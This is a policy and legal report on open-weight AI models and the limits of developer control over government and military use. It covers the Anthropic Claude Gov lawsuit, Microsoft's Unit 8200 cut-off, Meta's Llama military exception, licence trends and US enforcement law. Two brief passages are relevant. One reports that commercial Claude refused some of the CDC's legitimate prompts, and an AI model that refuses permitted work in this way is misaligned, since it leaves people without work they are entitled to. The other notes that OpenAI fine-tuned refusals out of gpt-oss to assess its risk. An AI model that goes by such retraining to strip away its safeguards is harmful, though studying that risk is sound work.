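# Open-weight models as governments' route around vendor control

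## What a developer controls, and what it gives up by releasing the weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Governments use these models alongside closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. Many developers limit what customers may do with their models, and some of those limits affect military and intelligence work. Vendor control is the developer's practical power to limit, watch, change or end a customer's use, and it depends mostly on where the model runs and who holds the weights. A government that rents access to a closed model depends at least partly on the vendor's continued consent, while one with its own copy of the weights can change the model and keep using it even if the developer objects.

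### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model produces text by arithmetic, in a process called inference. Software turns the user's words into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers using the model's weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a fragment of text). It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The weights are stored in a file and don't change unless someone trains the model further.

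OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes two open-weight models from a company better known for closed ones. In August 2025 OpenAI put their weights on a public website, free of charge, and named governments among the intended users. The larger model has 117 billion weights, uses about 5.1 billion of them for each token, and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. To run either, a user needs the file, the machine and a program that does the arithmetic, and several such programs are free. The user does not need the training data, an account with OpenAI or, after the download, a network connection. The biggest open models need many such processors and staff to look after them, so fewer users can run them.

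A closed model does the same arithmetic, usually on machines the customer does not control. The customer's software sends text over a network, with an access key that identifies the account, and gets text back.

Open weights are only partly like open-source software. Open-source programmers publish source code, which a person can read, edit and rebuild. A weights file contains billions of numbers, with no line reading "refuse questions about explosives" that a user could delete. Changing the model's behaviour takes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes releases ranging from technical papers alone to the weights together with the training data and code. With only the weights, a user can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into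 it.

But nobody can recall a copy of either. The technology companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of open models, concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

### Six levers in four settings

A vendor can hold six levers over a customer: access keys, contract terms, limits built into the model, monitoring of use, updates, and refusal to renew or support. Which of them work depends on the arrangement, and four arrangements cover most government use. In a hosted service, the customer sends requests to machines that the developer or a partner runs. In a government cloud, a closed model runs in data centres that a cloud company sets apart for official work. An air-gapped closed model runs on the customer's own machines, with no connection to outside networks. The fourth arrangement is a downloaded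 copy of open weights. (The middle two overlap, since clouds for classified work also have no link to the public internet. The difference is whether an outside company operates the machines.)

The best evidence on the government cloud comes from a lawsuit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sued after the US Defense Department, now styled the Department of War, labelled it a supply chain risk in a dispute over use limits. What Anthropic could do to a model after delivery was central to the case, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this for Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic had an interest in playing down its control over delivered models, but the government had just as strong an interest in proving that control and gave up trying. The technical findings are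 therefore fairly solid, even though a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge in a parallel case a month after the order, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

The fastest way for a developer to cut off a user is to revoke the access key. In a hosted service, the next request then fails. In a government cloud, the developer no longer controls access to the model. Anthropic told the appeals court that it has no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed its technology, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The cloud operator may still be able to cut off access, but it is a different company with its own contract and interests. An air-gapped machine sends no requests outside the building, so there is no key to revoke. A developer could in principle build an expiry date into the software around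 a closed model, though a military buyer would probably refuse it.

Contract terms can cover more arrangements than keys can, but they accomplish less on their own. The usage policy for Claude Gov allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, and it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The District Court called it "a purely contractual limit", one that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The same terms could cover an air-gapped copy. With open weights, a licence replaces the contract, and it may impose few restrictions. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which contains no list of forbidden uses.

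Limits built into a model apply wherever it runs, even when nobody is monitoring its use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Nothing in the court record suggests that anyone at Anthropic meant to obstruct the agency, and the company worked with its partners to fix the problem. A customer running a closed model in a government cloud or on an air-gapped machine gets the limits in the delivered version and normally has neither the right nor the tools to retrain it, while a holder of open weights has both. OpenAI assumed that some people would retrain gpt-oss. Before releasing it, the company fine-tuned versions that no longer refused requests in biology and cybersecurity, to find out how dangerous they would be. It judged that even these versions fell short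 of its threshold for high capability.

Monitoring is one of the first controls a developer loses. The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a reduced version, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Even that much monitoring is unusual on a customer's own hardware. Microsoft (2025), answering questions about its work for the Israeli military, acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers.

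The two sides in the Anthropic case argued most about updates. A developer can change a hosted service overnight. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic declared that its staff cannot log in to the Pentagon's systems to alter or disable a model, and that updates need the government's approval. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reported the government lawyer's reply from the courtroom audio: the department needs the latest models, and each installation gives the developer a chance to add a guardrail that the department cannot find by inspection. That is a fair point about any closed model, but updates give the developer control only if the customer wants a newer version. The department can test a version before deploying it, and it can keep the old one if it accepts falling behind. The developer of an open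 model has even less control, since it can add restrictions to the next release or withhold it, but can do nothing about the last one.

If a developer refuses to renew or support a hosted model, the government loses the service when the contract runs out. If a closed model is already installed outside the developer's servers, the government loses the right to use it and the supply of fixes, but the installed copy does not stop working by itself. Support matters because a defence system may need retuning as conditions change, and CSIS doubts that closed developers would give their weights to a rival contractor to do the retuning. Open weights let several contractors compete for that work. To avoid similar dependence in hardware, the US Army passed over a bid for a new assault aircraft that was $3.6 billion lower and chose a vendor that supplied full technical data for maintenance.

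| Lever | Hosted service | Closed model in a government cloud | Closed model on an air-gapped machine | Downloaded open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access keys | Work at once | Out of the developer's hands; the cloud operator may hold them | None, unless the software has a built-in expiry date | None |
| Contract terms | Yes | Yes, on paper | Yes, on paper | Only what the licence contains |
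| Built-in limits | Yes, and the developer can change them | Yes, as delivered | Yes, as delivered | Present at release; the holder can try to train them away |
| Usage monitoring | Yes, sometimes with power to block | In Claude Gov, scores that the developer cannot see | None by the developer | None |
| Updates | At the developer's choice | With the customer's approval | With the customer's approval, and by hand | The holder can ignore them |
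| Refusal to renew or support | Ends use | Ends fixes and the right to use; the file still works | Ends fixes and the right to use; the file still works | Ends future releases only; others can maintain the model |

A developer loses the most control between the first column and the second, when it lets its closed model run inside a classified cloud. It can then no longer control access to the model or monitor its use, even though the weights are unpublished. Publishing them takes away most of what remains: the contract, the durability of the built-in limits, and the developer's position as the only firm able to maintain the model.

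### Forbidding, noticing and ending

People arguing about vendor control tend to conflate three of a developer's powers: forbidding a use, by contract or licence; noticing it, by monitoring or by hearing of it some other way; and ending it, by cutting off something the customer needs. Any of these can exist without the others. Anthropic could forbid the Pentagon certain uses of Claude Gov, but it had no technical means of noticing or ending them. Built-in limits don't fit neatly into these categories, since a model that refuses a request blocks that one request without the developer noticing the attempted use.

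In 2025 Microsoft had all three powers over Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, but they worked very unevenly. According to press investigations summarised in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), from 2022 the unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, because it had concluded that it lacked the infrastructure to hold them itself. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

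Microsoft's standard terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but the company did not detect the problem on its own machines and learned of it from a newspaper. In May 2025, after a review that included interviews with dozens of employees, Microsoft announced that it had found no breach. On August 6, *The Guardian* published its account of the phone-call archive, and Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look again. The second review covered only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not open their files. The records showed storage use in the Netherlands and use of AI services that supported parts of the newspaper's story. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked *The Guardian* for reporting that drew on sources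 with information Microsoft could not access.

On September 25, seven weeks after that first article, Microsoft announced that it had "ceased and disabled" specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. The cut was narrow, and Microsoft still provides the Israeli defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI services such as translation, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The company also reports there that it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been within the terms.

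The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, before Microsoft cut off its access, according to *Guardian* reporting reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the data's next destination was Amazon's cloud. CBS News asked Amazon and the Israeli military about this but had received no answer by the time it published. Israeli officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and that the cut-off did no operational damage. They had reason to say this whether or not it was true, but the timing fits their account. There is little sign that Microsoft's withdrawal ended the surveillance programme.

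If Unit 8200 had kept the calls on its own servers and processed them with downloaded models, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft would have had a subscription to disable or storage records to check against *The Guardian*'s story. Such a setup is plausible because OpenAI has made Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, openly available. The newspaper's sources might still have talked, since what they knew did not come from Microsoft, so a developer could still have learned of the surveillance. It could then have complained of a licence breach, if the licence forbade surveillance, but it could not have switched the model off.

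Berger warns that if companies cut off security agencies more often, the agencies may stop relying on them. Replacing a company's storage is expensive, and the Israeli unit turned to Microsoft because it lacked the storage itself. Hosting a model is a much smaller burden. The larger gpt-oss model runs in 80 gigabytes, while the Israeli military data in the Netherlands took up more than 100,000 times that.

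## Meta's permission for military use of Llama

A government with the hardware to run an open model may still lack permission to use it. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under a licence with an acceptable use policy. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* already banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that US agencies working on defence and national security could use Llama despite the ban. It did not change the ban's wording, so the ban still applies to anyone without separate permission.

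### The announcement and its extensions

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced the permission in a blog post, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. The post named fourteen companies that would bring Llama to government agencies. They included the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril, the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and the integrators Palantir and Scale AI, which build models into government systems. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. Scale AI was doing work closer to combat, fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

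On the same day, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that similar agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also get access, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Israel was not on the list. The four countries and the United States share intelligence in an arrangement called Five Eyes.

Meta extended its permission a second time in September 2025, a day after the US government approved Llama for federal agencies, as The Sun (Malaysia) reported. Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union, according to *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025). It would consider more countries "in consultation with the US government", so an allied defence ministry that wants permission may need Washington's goodwill as well as Meta's.

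### How Meta made the exception

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) was the newest Llama licence at the time. It lets anyone use, copy, change and distribute the model worldwide for free if they follow the acceptable use policy, which is part of the licence. The policy lists military use among prohibited activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm. It also prohibits uses subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for weapons and technical information about them. Oracle's maintenance tool probably needed the exception too, if it handled documents about military aircraft.

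Users also promise not to "allow others to use" Llama for the forbidden purposes. A contractor that supplied a Llama system to an army would therefore break the terms even if its own staff never used the system for anything military.

Clegg's post does not mention the policy. Bloomberg and a report in the Deccan Herald described the decision as an exception. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* supports that description, since it still banned military use in August 2026. Meta edited the Llama 3 licence that month but changed only web addresses, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms.

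Llama 4 is better evidence because Meta had to issue a new policy for it five months after the announcement and could easily have included the exception. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans military use and espionage, as Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 did, and makes no exception for the United States or any other government. Read on its own, the policy forbids the Pentagon from using Llama 4.

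So the permission must exist outside the licence. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes one possible route, in which government agencies and their partners write to the company about a prohibited use and Meta considers requests case by case. Meta does not appear to have published the permission it gave in 2024, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a signed agreement or little more than the blog post, whether it automatically covers new models, or which prohibitions it lifts. The Llama 4 policy separately forbids weapon development, malicious code and any attempt to remove the model's safety measures, all of which a military customer might want.

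The form of the exception matters because of the termination clause. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets Meta end the licence of a user who breaches any term, and that user must then "delete and cease use of" the model. It gives Meta no general right to end the licence of a user who complies, so a hospital that follows the policy is fairly secure. A military user, however, depends on the separate permission. If Meta could withdraw that permission, continued military use would become a breach, and Meta could end the licence. Meta would have lost that option if it had simply deleted the ban. A court might well refuse to let Meta go back on its public announcement after contractors had spent money relying on it, but at least on paper Meta kept more control over its military users than the announcement suggests.

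In practice Meta would struggle to use that control. The company acknowledges in its FAQ that it cannot see what goes into or comes out of a downloaded model. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on disclosure, gave Meta zero for explaining how it enforces its use policy, publishing enforcement figures and naming its largest government contracts. These scores measure only disclosure, so Meta may still enforce the policy, but there is no public record that it does.

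The 2025 extension is also partly at odds with the published terms. Llama 4's policy withholds its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the European Union, but exempts end users of finished products. The French defence ministry could therefore buy a Llama 4 system from an American contractor, but a French contractor would apparently need separate permission to build one. Most of the partners Kaplan lists are American.

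### Meta's reasons and the objections

Clegg argued that the world would settle on a common open standard for AI, much as it had with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part. China was investing heavily in its own open models. If American models became the standard, the United States and its allies would benefit economically and militarily. Clegg also presented the decision as a patriotic duty for a company that owed its success to American values.

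The argument about standards supports publishing the weights more than it supports letting armies use them. Users had downloaded Llama more than 350 million times by August 2024, according to the Deccan Herald, all while the ban on military use was in force. A few dozen defence projects would add very little to that.

Meta also had reasons that Clegg left out. A week earlier its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors he was working to get Llama used throughout the federal government, according to the Bloomberg report on NDTV. The Deccan Herald report cited two people with knowledge of the company, who said executives feared harsh regulation of open models. Those fears had grown days before the announcement, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on an older Llama model. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as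 much about the battle for open-source AI*, doubted that Meta could have assembled so many partners in a couple of days just to answer that story, but thought the same political pressure was partly behind the decision. That seems right, because a government that relies on open models has a reason not to restrict them.

Other AI companies were relaxing their military limits at about the same time. *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) attributed the trend largely to money, since the companies had spent enormous sums on AI and the Defense Department had a budget of nearly $1 trillion. This explanation fits Meta less well than OpenAI or Anthropic, because the standard Llama licence is free and most of the revenue from a Llama system would go to the contractor.

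Clegg called Llama "open source" throughout the post, but Meyer pointed out that it met neither of two new definitions of open-source AI, one from the Open Source Initiative, which looks after the term, and one from the Linux Foundation. Meta does not disclose Llama's training data, and it restricts what people may do with the model. The military ban was one of those restrictions. Lifting it for selected governments did not make Llama open source, because the definitions require that anyone be free to use the model, and Meta was now choosing which countries' armies could. The OSAI Index (2025), which grades models on openness, still listed Llama 4's licence as one that the Open Source Initiative does not recognise.

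Developers who improved Llama before November 2024 did so under a policy that forbade military use. Meta's announcement mentions no attempt to consult them, although Clegg credited open-source progress to thousands of developers around the world. They have a reasonable grievance but probably not a legal claim, because the ban binds people who license the model from Meta, and nothing in the licence obliges Meta to keep it. A developer who modifies Llama owns the modifications, but a defence contractor can ignore them and start from Meta's original weights. The people whose public Facebook and Instagram posts went into Llama 4's training data had even less say over military use.

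A more serious objection is that Meta attached no visible limits to the permission. Bloomberg reported that the company would have no say in how US agencies or their partners used Llama. A spokesperson responded that countries are responsible for using AI ethically and in line with international law. Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov, by contrast, kept bans on some surveillance and weapons uses. Meta has not said publicly that it asked for anything similar.

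### What the permission changed

The announcement allowed companies that wanted to comply with Llama's licence to use the model for military work. It gave the Pentagon no new technical ability, since the weights were already on the internet and the researchers who built ChatBIT had needed nobody's consent to use them.

Before the exception, a contractor that built a military product on Llama risked a lawsuit and an order to delete the model at the centre of its system. It would also have had to explain to its customer why it was selling a product that broke Meta's terms. A large listed company such as Lockheed Martin would have had little reason to take that risk when it could pay for another model. Meta's permission removed most of this risk, at least for the partners Meta named.

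Those partners had probably heard earlier, since Clegg described the work at Scale AI and Lockheed Martin as already under way. Either Meta had cleared it privately or the companies had started without waiting for permission. The public announcement probably mattered more to everyone else, such as smaller contractors and the lawyers who review an agency's purchases.

Some of the smaller companies built on Llama, according to a later Meta post about its national security work. Legion Intelligence, a start-up, used it in SOFChat, a system for US Special Operations Command. EdgeRunner AI made a version that runs offline on an ordinary laptop, for tasks such as translation and finding safe places to land an aircraft. Meta claims that SOFChat lets special forces write intelligence reports 18 times faster, but does not explain how the speedup was measured. The examples show that contractors were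 willing to acknowledge publicly that they had built military products on Llama, which before the exception would have meant admitting a breach of Meta's terms.

The permission also let Meta help the military openly. By September 2025, it was working with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command on a pilot project that used AI and augmented reality to speed up routine repairs. A developer can hardly provide engineers for a use it forbids, and a downloaded model does not come with this kind of help.

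By permitting military use of Llama, Meta gave up most of its control over that use. Its written ban had been its main control, because it had never been able to detect military use of a downloaded model or stop it by technical means.

### Written limits in later licences

Meta kept its ban on military use of Llama but made exceptions. Developers of newer open models have mostly stopped imposing such bans. Under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, a defence agency does not need the developer's permission to use the model, and the developer cannot revoke the licence.

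Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI and also publishes models, changed course within two months. In October 2025 the *Open Model License Agreement* of NVIDIA (2025) still required users to follow the company's ethics terms, and it ended their rights automatically if they weakened a safety guardrail without putting in a similar one suited to their purpose. An army that trained away a model's refusals could therefore have lost its licence without anyone at Nvidia knowing. This was stricter than Meta's termination clause, which requires Meta to act. Nvidia could also change the terms to comply with new laws, and users then had to accept the new version or stop using the model.

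In December, NVIDIA (2025) issued a separate, irrevocable licence for its Nemotron models, with no guardrail or ethics clause. A user loses the licence only by suing someone over patents or copyright in the model or its output. NVIDIA (2026) repeated those terms in a general agreement the following April. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) uses OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models.

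Google once claimed more power than any of them. Its *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered earlier versions of its open model Gemma, reserved a right to restrict "remotely or otherwise" any use that Google reasonably believed broke the agreement. Google could do this where it hosts the model, but it cannot reach a copy running offline, so there the clause amounts to a demand that the user stop. The terms also incorporated a list of forbidden uses, and the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) reserved Google's right to update that list. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) then announced that the new version would use the Apache 2.0 license.

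Meta followed in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which is smaller than the largest Llama models. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0 too.

| Model or licence | Forbidden uses | What can end or limit the user's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | A long list, including military use and espionage | Meta may terminate for any breach |
| Nvidia Open Model License (October 2025) | Uses that conflict with Nvidia's ethics terms | Weakening a guardrail without a similar replacement; suing over patents or copyright |
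| Nvidia Nemotron licence (December 2025) | None beyond trade law | Suing over patents or copyright |
| Gemma, earlier terms | A separate list that Google can update | Google may restrict use that it believes breaks the terms |
| gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer (Apache 2.0) | None | Suing over patents ends the patent licence only |

Military demand is probably not the main cause of this shift. *Meta Reopens Its Models*, by the technology analyst firm Futurum Group, attributes Meta's choice to commercial customers' unwillingness to build products on models whose licences carry conditions. That is too strong, since many companies built products on Llama, but conditions do take up customers' time and add to their legal fees. Once one good model is available without conditions, competing developers have a reason to drop theirs.

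The change does not apply to earlier models. Llama 4 keeps its ban, and Google still had the old Gemma terms on its site in August 2026. Closed models also keep their usage policies. But for new open-weight models, these four American developers have largely given up written limits on use, and with them the ability to treat governments differently. Meta added allies to its Llama list a few at a time and promised to consult the US government about the next ones, whereas Muse Glimmer's licence gives the Chinese army the same rights as the Pentagon.

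## Whether a licence can be enforced against a government

Meta still bans military use of Llama by any army that lacks its permission. To stop an army that used Llama anyway, Meta would have to find out about the breach, terminate the licence, sue, and persuade a court to order the army to stop. Getting such an order against the US government is close to impossible, because federal law gives copyright owners money from the government instead.

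### Finding a breach and ending the licence

Developers cannot see how people use a downloaded model, so they usually learn of a breach from someone else, such as a journalist, a leaker or the users themselves. An agency doing classified work is unlikely to publish an account of it.

A developer that learns of military use can enforce its licence against it only if the licence forbids that use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in January 2026. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0. Downloads are a poor measure of what governments use, but most developers in the sample would have had no licence term to invoke against an army.

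Some developers publish a list of forbidden uses separately from a permissive licence. Alibaba has done this for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Such a list is probably hard to enforce in court. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without limiting the purpose of use, so it tends to override the list, and US courts have been sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link and may never have seen.

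Where the ban is part of the licence, as with Llama, the developer can send a notice of termination. The file keeps working, so the developer has to sue a user who ignores the notice. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, even in easy cases. For example, people were using open image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent, which the licences almost universally prohibited. In 2023, Meta took the milder step of sending copyright takedown requests to unofficial sites hosting the first Llama, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the requests.

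### Money instead of an order to stop

A copyright owner who proves infringement by a private company can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop. Section 1498(b) of Title 28 of the US Code rules this out when the infringer is the federal government. According to the text reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States*, the owner's "exclusive action" is a suit in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The law works much like the government's power to take land for a road if it pays the landowner.

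The same rule covers contractors and subcontractors if they act for the government and with its "authorization or consent". According to *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, a contractor covered by the rule can have a suit in an ordinary federal court dismissed outright. So Meta probably couldn't get around the rule by suing Scale AI over its work for the Pentagon.

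Under the section, an owner can generally recover only for infringement in the three years before it sued, not counting any time an agency spent considering a written claim. The section also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. A developer therefore cannot use it to seek compensation for copies made on an overseas base, and would need some other law under which the US government has agreed to be sued.

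Section 1498(b) also covers only copyright. A developer could instead argue that the agency accepted the licence as a contract and then broke it. The Tucker Act sends most contract claims against the United States to the same Court of Federal Claims, where the usual remedy is again money. The developer would also have to show that someone with authority to commit the government had agreed to the terms. An engineer who clicked "accept" on a download page probably had no such authority.

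A contract claim against a contractor looks more promising. The contractor can bind itself, and Section 1498(b) does not protect it from a claim that it broke its own promise. A judge could in principle order the contractor to keep that promise, but judges often prefer to award damages, and the government would object if the order disrupted a military system.

### What the Navy paid for 429,000 installations

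No developer appears to have brought a Section 1498(b) claim over model weights, so the best guide to what a developer would receive is a dispute about ordinary software. The German company Bitmanagement made BS Contact Geo, a program for viewing three-dimensional graphics. The US Navy used it to show staff virtual versions of its bases. The Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), the last appeal ruling in the case, describes the history of the dispute.

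The Navy first bought seat licences, each covering one computer. In 2012 the two sides switched to a floating licence, which let the Navy install the program on any number of computers as long as no more than 20 people used it at once. A tracking program called Flexera was supposed to count the users and lock out anyone above the limit, but it did not work as intended, so nothing limited the number of users. The Navy began a wide rollout in 2013 and eventually put the program on more than 429,000 computers. It had paid for 119 copies, according to *Stopped in its Tracks* (2021), a note on the case by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

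Bitmanagement sued in July 2016 and lost the first trial because the judge found that its dealings with the Navy had created an implied licence to copy the program. In 2021 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, agreed that the licence existed but ruled that tracking use with Flexera was a condition of it. This mattered because a condition limits the permission itself, so copying without meeting it is infringement, whereas breaking a covenant, a promise made alongside the permission, leads only to a contract claim. The Navy had not met the condition, so it had infringed.

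The company asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400. The courts instead considered what the two sides would have agreed in 2013 if they had negotiated a licence for the Navy's actual use. The Navy had usage logs for only two of the three years, so the trial judge used the busier year's figure, 224 users, for the missing year. That gave 597 individual users at $200 each, or $119,400. The judge added 100 floating licences at $350 each, or $35,000, because both sides had hoped that use would grow.

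The award totalled $154,400, about 36 cents per installation. The Federal Circuit upheld it in January 2025, eight and a half years after Bitmanagement sued. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring pointed out that the failure to track users had made the lawsuit possible and helped keep the award small. Bitmanagement also had little bargaining power in the imagined negotiation. It was short of money in 2013, the Navy was one of its most important customers, and other potential customers were looking at a free alternative.

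A developer of open weights would be in an even weaker position. Meta charges nothing for Llama and has given US agencies permission to use it, and several competing models are also free. A court could reasonably find that the Pentagon would have paid very little for a licence. It would not help Meta much to argue that it would have refused to license a particular use, such as choosing targets, at any price, because the Federal Circuit treats infringement by the government as "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license" and then looks for a fair price. The owner can instead choose the minimum statutory damages, which are $750.

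It isn't clear that a breach of a use policy would count as infringement. The Navy's condition limited how it could copy and run the program, while a ban on military use limits what the copy is for. Henderson and Lemley explain that a licensor can sue for copyright infringement only over limits tied to the rights copyright grants, such as the right to copy. Other limits are covenants, or promises. Llama's licence makes compliance with the use policy part of its terms, so Meta could argue that the ban is a condition, but a court might well treat it as a covenant.

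A more recent case shows that the government can owe much more when the software has a commercial price. In 2013 the Defense Department bought a limited number of licences for TETRA, 4DD's program for exchanging data between health record systems. *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026), another Wiley publication, reports that TETRA's copy-detection tools were off for security reasons, which left the government to monitor its own compliance. It failed to do so, and the lead contractor made thousands of unauthorised copies. 4DD found out, and while the two sides were negotiating a payment, an official ordered the deletion of every copy the government held. The trial court later penalised the government about $1.1 million for destroying evidence.

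4DD sought more than $5 billion and won $12.7 million. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit set that award aside, partly because the trial judge had counted the project's later cancellation against 4DD, even though nobody could have foreseen it in the imagined negotiation. The next award could therefore be higher. But the appeal judges also ruled that the government never owes extra damages for deliberate infringement, so an agency that knowingly ignores a licence owes no more than one that loses count of its copies.

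### Whether weights have copyright

All of this assumes that copyright protects model weights. Henderson and Lemley think it probably does not, for two reasons. First, US copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the training data and the method, an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. The US Copyright Office has compared writing a prompt for an AI to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and training a model looks similar. Second, copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation. Weights arguably fall under that exclusion because they specify how a computer turns an input into an output.

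The best argument that copyright protects model weights comes from ordinary software. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled that copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, infringed Apple's copyright even though people can't readily read the code. A downloaded weights file is also an exact copy of something a company spent a great deal to make. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of code a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote a text that training then translates into weights. Their answer seems right under current law. The Supreme Court ruled in a 1991 case about telephone directories that the expense of making something is not enough to give it copyright protection.

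Developers could try to find copyright somewhere else in the package, but the options are poor:

- **The selection of training data.** Most of the collecting and filtering is automatic, the text mostly belongs to other people, and the finished model does not resemble the dataset.
- **Works the model has memorised.** A developer could train its own copyrighted text into the weights and claim that every copy of the model contains it. AI companies would hardly want to argue this while authors are suing them on the same theory.
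- **The software that runs the model.** This may well have copyright, but users can switch to another program that reads the same weights.

Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose US chapter comes from the law firm Sidley Austin, reports that as of mid-2026 no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights. The guide, too, considers such copyright unlikely. It adds that the owner of a US work must generally register it before suing for infringement, so a developer might have to persuade the Copyright Office to register its weights before it could sue the Pentagon.

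The law abroad is no more settled. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) reported that in March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court protected an image-transforming model made by the owner of the video app Douyin, but relied on unfair-competition law and rejected copyright. The European Union has a separate right in databases, but Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* doubts that weights have the "systematic or methodical arrangement" that a database needs. It also notes that the EU's top court has read "database" broadly enough to cover a topographical map.

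Without copyright, the developer of a closed model can still rely on trade secrecy and contract. Publishing the weights gives up the secrecy, so an open-weight licence can then be enforced only as a contract, if at all. A contract binds only the parties to it. If a contractor accepts Llama's terms and passes the file to an agency that never agreed to them, Meta may have a claim against the contractor but none against the agency. Some US courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright leaves free to copy. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to be less vulnerable to this objection than bans on building a competing product, but they still advise developers not to rely on them much.

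If the developer lost copyright, it would also lose its claim under Section 1498(b), which covers only copyrighted works, and the agency would not owe it even the $750.

### ChatBIT and other Chinese military projects

The clearest known breaches of Llama's military ban come from China. Days before Meta's announcement, the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six researchers from three institutions. Two of these belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, to gather and process intelligence and to answer commanders' questions. Later versions might help with strategic planning and command decisions.

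It is hard to judge how good ChatBIT was. The researchers reported that it beat some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, identified one of those models as Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned version of Llama. Cheung identified the tests as BLEU and ROUGE, which score how closely a text matches a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogue should beat a general one at matching military answers. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That comparison is a little unfair, since ChatBIT's makers got the benefit of Meta's larger training run for free. The researchers did not report whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

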